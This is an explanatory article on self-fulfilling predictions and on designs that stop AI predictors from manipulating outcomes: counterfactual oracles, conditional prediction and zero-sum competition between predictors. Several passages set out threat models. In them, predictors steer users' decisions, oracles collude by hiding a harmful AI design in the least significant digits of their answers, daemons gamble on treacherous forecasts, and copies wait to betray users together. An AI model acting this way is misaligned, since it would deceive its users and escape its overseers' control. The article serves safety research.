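Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the flat case is the exception. If the response curve is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Even when the world dampens the forecast's influence and there is only one fixed point, the best-scoring forecast can differ from it.

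When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the errors that improve the score are those that push the forecast away from 50 per cent, and they can push it past a confidence threshold. Suppose the only fixed point for a bank's risk is 85 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true risk by half a point. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a predictor that reported honestly would abstain. But the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent, which passes the threshold and raises the true risk to 92.5 per cent.

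The size of these errors depends on how much influence the forecast has. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of the response curve multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. With a slope of 0.1, the gap is at most five percentage points. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, in which the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

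A different scoring rule can solve part of the problem. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as they like. However, the rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. With a maximum slope of 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, it makes accuracy near two-thirds about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near one half. They proved that any rule this accurate has a similar defect, so a model trained on it might forecast badly over much of the range. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a theoretical model where users can audit the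 expert.

A rule that makes forecasts almost perfectly honest still favours one of the extreme fixed points, and a developer cannot learn from the rule whether that extreme is the calm one.

Developers can avoid this preference by using ordinary gradient descent, which treats outcomes as given. The system then has no incentive to exaggerate or to prefer one fixed point to another, so Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer. The fixed point it reaches depends on where it started.

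This kind of training also makes an agreement rule more likely to work, since models with different starting points may settle on different forecasts. But the models must learn from separate outcomes. If all five train on what happens after the same published forecast, they learn from the same bank failures and end up at the same fixed point.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Medicine offers more realistic examples. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) imagines Chris, a patient in a coma whose brain tests point to a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and Chris dies. The prediction comes true whether or not he could have recovered. If doctors always act this way, a model trained on their records will predict with high confidence that such patients die, and every other model trained on those records will predict the same.

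van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy holds steady or improves. By accuracy they mean discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

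Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only patients with the better prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

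As an invented example, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 per cent of the slow group and 50 per cent of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, survival in the fast group drops to 30 per cent. The new policy therefore lowers overall survival from 60 to 50 per cent, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups are easier to tell apart.

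The formal result covers a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above some threshold. If treatment does not make that outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall, however well or badly the model discriminated before.

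Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before:

| Model predicts | Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Everyone | Those likely to survive | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | No one | Those likely to survive | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
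| Heart attack | No one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, only one group's treatment changes. In the first row, patients with a poor prognosis lose their treatment, so a rise in AUC means they are doing worse than before. In the last row, high-risk patients gain a treatment. If it works, they have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from everyone else, so the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

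The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, models could be harmful without extreme treatment effects, and some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated cases, such as continuous features or an earlier policy that varied between patients, to future work.

A calibration check detects the problem better than the AUC does, at least at first. In the numerical example, the model predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 per cent of them now survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the group whose care changed.

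However, the alarm stops if the hospital retrains the model. The new version predicts 30 per cent survival for the fast group, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 30 per cent survive, so retraining again would preserve the harmful policy. The model is now calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70, and any competing model trained on the new records will agree with it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the effect on patients directly. In a cluster randomised trial, some care teams get access to the model and others do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. This would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example however accurate the model looked. They warn that guidance from American and European regulators on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance.

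### When self-fulfilling predictions help

Some self-fulfilling predictions are beneficial, so blocking all of them would do harm too. The children in Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment benefited from their teachers' raised expectations. Money has value partly because everyone expects it to keep its value, and Demski lists disrupting such an expectation as one way a predictor could go wrong.

The calm bank forecast can also be useful. Suppose depositors are nervous, and the bank in the illustration has a 20 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 5 per cent reduces the risk to 5 per cent. With five independent models that choose evenly between the extremes, the agreement rule usually withholds this forecast, and the bank's overall risk is

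(1/32) × 0.95 + (1/32) × 0.05 + (30/32) × 0.20 ≈ 0.22.

That risk is much lower than the 50 per cent risk from following one model, but more than four times the risk under the calm forecast.

Correct forecasts can also help people to coordinate. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that forecast how crowded a road or cafeteria will be. People read the forecast and choose when to go, which changes the crowds. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of diners who come at noon is 0.9 − 0.8q, where q is the published forecast of that share. If the system forecasts 70 per cent, many diners avoid noon and only 34 per cent come. If it then forecasts 34 per cent, about 63 per cent come. Only a forecast of 50 per cent is correct, because half the diners then come.

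Geiger and colleagues call a correct forecast of this kind a self-fulfilling prophecy, although here forecasting a bigger crowd makes the crowd smaller. They proved that such a forecast leads people to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Each person picks the best time given the forecast, so if the forecast is right, each has picked the best time given what everyone else actually does. The proof assumes that people trust the forecast and that it covers everything they need to know about the others' behaviour.

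They also showed that a correct forecast can exist when the system sees only the total number of people at each time, as long as people's preferences vary enough. People with the same preferences would all respond to a forecast the same way, which makes coordination difficult. One of their learning algorithms performed well in a large experiment in a real cafeteria.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In a bank run, for example, each depositor does best to withdraw their money if all the others are withdrawing theirs. A correct forecast can coordinate people on a run as effectively as it can coordinate them on a convenient lunch hour.

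Developers could reward a predictor for good outcomes as well as accuracy, and Perdomo notes that the loss function can include such a goal. But this would give the predictor a reason to steer events, and the developers would have to specify the goal correctly. Oesterheld and colleagues, more modestly, suggest using a predictor that reports fixed points only in situations with a single, desirable fixed point. Sometimes people can create such a situation by changing how the world responds to forecasts. If the government credibly guaranteed all deposits in advance, depositors would have no reason to run, whatever the forecast. The response curve in the illustration would stay flat at 5 per cent, so no ruinous forecast could come true.

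## Hidden predictions and competition between predictors

A confidence threshold and an agreement rule test a forecast after the predictor has produced it. Two other designs change how developers score the predictor, so that it gains nothing by influencing the outcome. One scores only the forecasts nobody has read. The other uses two predictors and rewards each only for being more accurate than its rival.

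### Scoring only hidden predictions

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the first design, which they called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it from their control.

After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automated process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

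R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if it was published.

For the bank, let h be the probability of hiding the forecast and r₀ the risk of failure when nobody reads one. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected score for a forecast q is

h × [(q − r₀)² + r₀(1 − r₀)].

This formula has r₀ where the formula for a published forecast had r(q). Because r₀ does not depend on q, the predictor can improve only the first term, and it does best by forecasting r₀. Starting a panic would not help, because the predictor is scored only when nobody has read the forecast.

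Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. When the oracle's prediction was hidden, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to zero in steps of one. When it was published, a company's profit was 70 per cent of its original figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The oracle, a small neural network trained only on hidden cases, learned to predict the profits companies made when predictions were hidden almost perfectly, but its predictions were still wrong when published. For a company that would have made 6, it predicted 6, and the company then made 7.8. An oracle retrained on published outcomes would have settled on a prediction of 10.5 for that company, which is correct once published but far above the 6 it would otherwise have made.

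The hidden-case forecast therefore describes a world in which no forecast is published. Suppose the bank from the previous section has a 20 per cent risk of failure in that world. Publishing a forecast of 20 per cent reassures the depositors, and the risk falls to 5 per cent. If the risk without publication were 60 per cent, publishing that figure would raise it to 72.5 per cent. The design removes the predictor's incentive to cause a panic, but publishing an honest forecast can still cause one.

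A warning often needs to describe what would happen if the forecast were not made. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to be self-defeating, so that the predicted harm is avoided. The 2014 Ebola forecast was useful for this reason.

### Hidden cases and the two defences

Hiding some predictions at random, including confident ones, provides evidence that a confidence threshold alone would not, because a threshold withholds only low-confidence predictions. In the earlier extension of Kosoy's A/B model, a chance run of eight As usually led the predictor to announce A permanently, although A happened only 70 per cent of the time when no prediction was announced. Suppose the system hides one announcement in twenty, and the predictor learns only from rounds in which nobody heard an announcement. Each hidden round has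 a 30 per cent chance of producing B, and a single B will usually bring the estimate back below the threshold of 0.9. The first B in a hidden round comes after about 67 rounds in total, on average.

An agreement rule benefits in the same way. Models trained on cases where the prediction was hidden would learn the risk a bank faces when no prediction affects it, and any agreement between them would be about that risk.

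In medicine, hiding predictions at random creates a built-in trial. If the hospital in the radiotherapy example hid some predictions and treated those patients as before, 50 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 30 per cent when doctors acted on the model. The model would keep predicting 50 per cent, and doctors who read that prediction would still withhold treatment. Hiding predictions would therefore not end the harm, but the hospital could detect it by comparing the two groups, as in the randomised trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. About 50 hidden cases would usually be enough to detect a gap this large.

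If developers combine random hiding with a threshold, depositors who treat silence as a warning may react to the random silences too. The hidden cases will then no longer show the undisturbed risk. The developers could announce which silences were random, but depositors could then infer from any other silence that the predictor was unsure.

### What hiding costs

Some forecasts have to be hidden, and these have to include forecasts of the events that matter. If runs happen on 2 per cent of days and the system hides 1 per cent of forecasts, a run will coincide with a hidden forecast about once in 14 years. A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* warned that learning could become extremely slow, and that the zero rewards for published answers could mislead the learner. Another suggested skipping the learning step for published answers and training the predictor on other data first.

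The automated process also needs an outcome to score. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the system is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids withholding real answers by hiding them only in the model that the system uses for planning, but the system's answers are then only as good as that model.

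Hidden scoring has mixed effects on daemons. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the hidden cases as randomly chosen training rounds. Because the draw comes after the answer, the predictor cannot predict whether a given round will be used for training. Training under this scheme has no end point, so it is harder for a daemon to behave well only until training ends, as Hubinger feared it might.

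A daemon could still gamble on its treacherous forecast being published, which would happen 99 times out of 100 if the system hides 1 per cent of answers. With hidden scoring, the daemon would gain no weight if the published forecast caused a bank run, but it would also lose none if the forecast turned out to be false. The margin rule and the agreement rule can help because they compare hypotheses before anyone reads the answer.

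Dai listed other unsolved problems with the design. A predictor might believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will change the outcomes used to score it, or that a hostile agent will take control of the scoring. Dai therefore considered it misleading to call the design safe. Dai at first thought that a simple automated score would at least rule out tampering, but changed position after the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that a capable predictor might interfere with the physical system that the scoring depends on. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not train a predictor to do this. On that view, the danger comes from a system that has acquired its own goals.

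### Several oracles

Hiding one forecast is of little use if people can read another. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle for the same bank, each hides 1 per cent of its forecasts independently, and either forecast alone can start a panic. Both oracles currently forecast about 95 per cent. When the first company hides its forecast, the second usually publishes, so the risk in the first oracle's hidden cases is

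0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.94.

The same holds for the second oracle. Each learns to forecast 94 per cent, which still causes a full panic. The two forecasts agree and pass a threshold of 0.9, although the bank's risk would be only 5 per cent if both were hidden. The companies could solve this by sharing one random draw, so that they always hide their forecasts together. If they kept separate draws and counted only the rounds in which both forecasts were hidden, they could score only one round in 10,000.

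Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden. The first oracle may anticipate this and predict what happens in a world where people read the second answer.

Oracles might also help each other deliberately. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that two counterfactual oracles are enough for this to happen. Each oracle is indifferent to what happens when people read its own answer, so it could include in that answer the design of a harmful AI that would give the other oracle a perfect score. If both do this, each benefits when its own answer is hidden and the other's is published. They could put the design in the least significant digits of their answers, with little loss of accuracy.

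This exchange requires each oracle to expect the other to cooperate if it does. An oracle that treats the other's answer as fixed gains nothing by sending such a message. But a commenter argued that the same result could arise without bargaining. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the world as it would be without its own answer. If both predictions happened to encode the same harmful program, and that program then controlled prices and harvests, each prediction would be accurate because of the other. The commenter proposed that each oracle assume that every similar computation also gives no answer.

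Shorter answers do not necessarily help. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a small set of answers that people consider safe, but two oracles that can each send five bits could each supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message if users cannot check and score the first half before asking for the second.

### Predictions conditional on a decision

A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if people ignore its forecast. Rubi Hudson, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Johannes Treutlein treat this as a special case of conditional prediction in *Conditional prediction with zero sum training solves self*. In conditional prediction, the predictor forecasts the outcome of each possible response, and its users then choose one. If a forecast can influence the world only through the users' response, it cannot change the outcome of any given response.

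A prediction can still influence which response people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit. A certain type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. The unit gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 70 per cent. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70 per cent. With that forecast, patients don't get the extra care and more of them die.

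Asking a single predictor for two conditional forecasts does not solve the problem. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without extra care and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with it. Lower scores are better, so the predictor scores better if patients go without extra care. It can cause this by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The unit then withholds the care, so nobody tests the claim.

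Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can guarantee honesty from a single predictor whose user always chooses the option that looks best. The user could sometimes choose at random from all the options, but would then occasionally choose terrible ones.

### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to have two predictors forecast the result of each option and to score each one relative to the other. Suppose their forecasts for the chosen option are q₁ and q₂, and the true probability is p. With the Brier score, the first predictor's reward is its rival's expected score minus its own:

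[(q₂ − p)² + p(1 − p)] − [(q₁ − p)² + p(1 − p)] = (q₂ − p)² − (q₁ − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which made predictable outcomes attractive, cancels. If the rival is honest, the first predictor's reward is zero if it is also honest and negative otherwise, whichever option the user chooses. Making the outcome more predictable helps both predictors equally, so neither gains an advantage. With more than two predictors, the rule compares each one with the average score of the others.

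The main theorem assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. It also assumes that the user judges each option by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it, then chooses the option that looks best. In every Nash equilibrium among the predictors, the user chooses the option that is truly best and receives honest forecasts for it. The predictors also have no incentive to lie about the other options.

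Rewards add up to zero, and in equilibrium each predictor's expected reward is zero. The proof shows that any harmful lie would give some predictor a chance to earn more than that. In the intensive care example, there are two cases:

- **A bad option looks too good.** Suppose one predictor claims that the risk without extra care is only 10 per cent, and the unit withholds care. The other can forecast the true 90 per cent without changing the decision, because the unit goes by the more favourable forecast. It then earns (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64.
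- **The best option looks too bad.** Suppose both predictors claim that the risk with extra care is 95 per cent. Either one can switch to the true 20 per cent, which persuades the unit to give the care, and earn (0.95 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.56.

With two predictors, the user can average the forecasts instead, provided their preferences meet a standard condition that covers anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not be able to move the average far enough. Hudson also proved that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves these results must have this zero-sum form, so developers are unlikely to create such incentives by accident.

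The options have to be specific, because if people compare restaurants without saying what they will order, a forecast can still influence what they order. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that users can repeatedly halve the set, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand options.

Developers of a public forecast can treat each possible publication as an option. For the bank predictor, they could ask for the risk of failure if they publish 5 per cent, if they publish 95 per cent, and if they publish nothing. Honest answers would be 5, 95 and 20 per cent respectively, and the developers could then publish the 5 per cent forecast. Neither confidence thresholds nor model agreement could choose between the 5 and 95 per cent forecasts, because either would be correct if published.

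Competition is less useful for forecasts that are not conditional on a decision. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson considers a case where one predictor publishes a forecast q and a second, having seen it, makes a secret forecast. The second does best by forecasting r(q), so the first scores −(q − r(q))², which is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else. In the earlier example with a single fixed point at 85 per cent, the predictor would forecast 85 per cent instead of exaggerating to 100 per cent, so a threshold of 0.9 would block the forecast. However, this score gives the predictor no reason to prefer a calm fixed point to a ruinous one.

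### Experiments

Hudson tested conditional forecasts in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences read the forecasts and tended to choose the actions that looked best. The training method deliberately accounted for how forecasts affected the user's choice, which gave the predictors an incentive to manipulate that choice.

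Without competition, the predictor steered the user towards predictable actions, which made it the most accurate of all on the actions the user chose. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

Hudson could make predictors compete without training a second model. In one version, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In another, the same network produced two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called dropout. Both versions prevented manipulation about equally well.

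A second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition against an identical copy reduced manipulation about as well as removing the incentive to manipulate from training. Competition between the two dropout versions reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that small differences between the versions give the more accurate one a reason to get a disputed action chosen, which exposes the other's error. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts, used more than two predictors or trained on historical data first.

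The simulation shows that the incentives can work during training, but its predictors were simple networks with no goals of their own. Hudson therefore regards the theorems as the main result, and doubts that experiments on larger current models would reveal much about more goal-directed ones.

### Competition compared with agreement

Under an agreement rule, one dissenting hypothesis can block an action. Hudson's rule uses the most favourable forecast, so one honest predictor is enough to keep a good option available when its rival gives that option a bad forecast. This works because both predictors choose their forecasts to get a high score. A daemon might instead make one forecast that scores badly in order to bring about a particular decision. In the intensive care example, it could forecast that only 1 per cent of patients would die without extra care. The unit would believe the forecast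 and withhold extra care, and 90 per cent would die.

An agreement check would catch this claim, because the honest predictor would forecast 90 per cent. But a simple veto would undermine the proof. Suppose both predictors falsely claim that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care, and the unit scores neither of them when they disagree. If one predictor switched to the true forecast, it would trigger the veto and receive no score, so both could continue to make the false claim.

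A query can avoid this. When the forecasts disagree, the unit could ask a doctor to decide and then score both predictors on whatever the doctor chose. As long as the doctor sometimes chose extra care, truthful forecasts about it would score better.

Hudson also describes a rule of always choosing an option on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory, this gives the predictors a strict incentive to be honest about every option. But if their forecasts contain even slight errors, the rule can lead to an arbitrarily bad choice, whereas an agreement rule would lead to more cautious choices.

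### Copies, unequal predictors and collusion

Correlated errors weaken an agreement rule, but competition works best when the predictors know the same things. If one knows more than its rival, it may again have an incentive to manipulate the decision. Suppose one predictor knows the true risks and its rival always forecasts 50 per cent. An honest forecast earns the better predictor (0.5 − p)², where p is the true risk. This is 0.16 without extra care and 0.09 with it. If the unit averages the forecasts, the better predictor can claim that the risk with extra care is 95 per cent, which makes the average 72.5 per cent with extra care and 70 per cent without. The unit then withholds extra care, and the better predictor earns 0.16 instead of 0.09.

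Using two copies of one model solves this problem, though both copies will share any honest mistakes. It also creates a new problem, because identical forecasts always score zero and a model that expects its copy to do whatever it does therefore has no reason to be honest. Hudson notes that copies help only if each treats the other's forecast as fixed, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this.

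Separate models may have private information. Each should then forecast what will happen given that the user chooses an option, and that choice reveals something about what the other model knows. Hudson worked on this problem at length and, in Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, called a general solution unlikely without unrealistic assumptions. However, differences in information had no effect in the simulation.

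Caspar Oesterheld suggested a mechanism that does not require equal knowledge. One predictor recommends an action and is rewarded according to how good the outcome is for the user, while a second predicts the action's outcome and is scored for accuracy. The drawback is that developers have to judge correctly which outcomes are good in order to reward the first predictor. Hudson's method avoids this, but Oesterheld pointed out that it requires people to compare whole distributions of possible outcomes, which may be harder than judging the one that occurs.

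Predictors that care only about their scores cannot gain by colluding, because their rewards always add up to zero, but daemons with other goals can. Two daemons could both advise against the best option and recommend a harmful one, and two copies of a model would contain the same daemon. A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post argued that training would eliminate collusion that regularly lowered a model's score, so any that remained would be rare or come in a sudden burst. If both predictors wait for the same moment to betray their users, neither competition nor a test of whether they agree will expose them.
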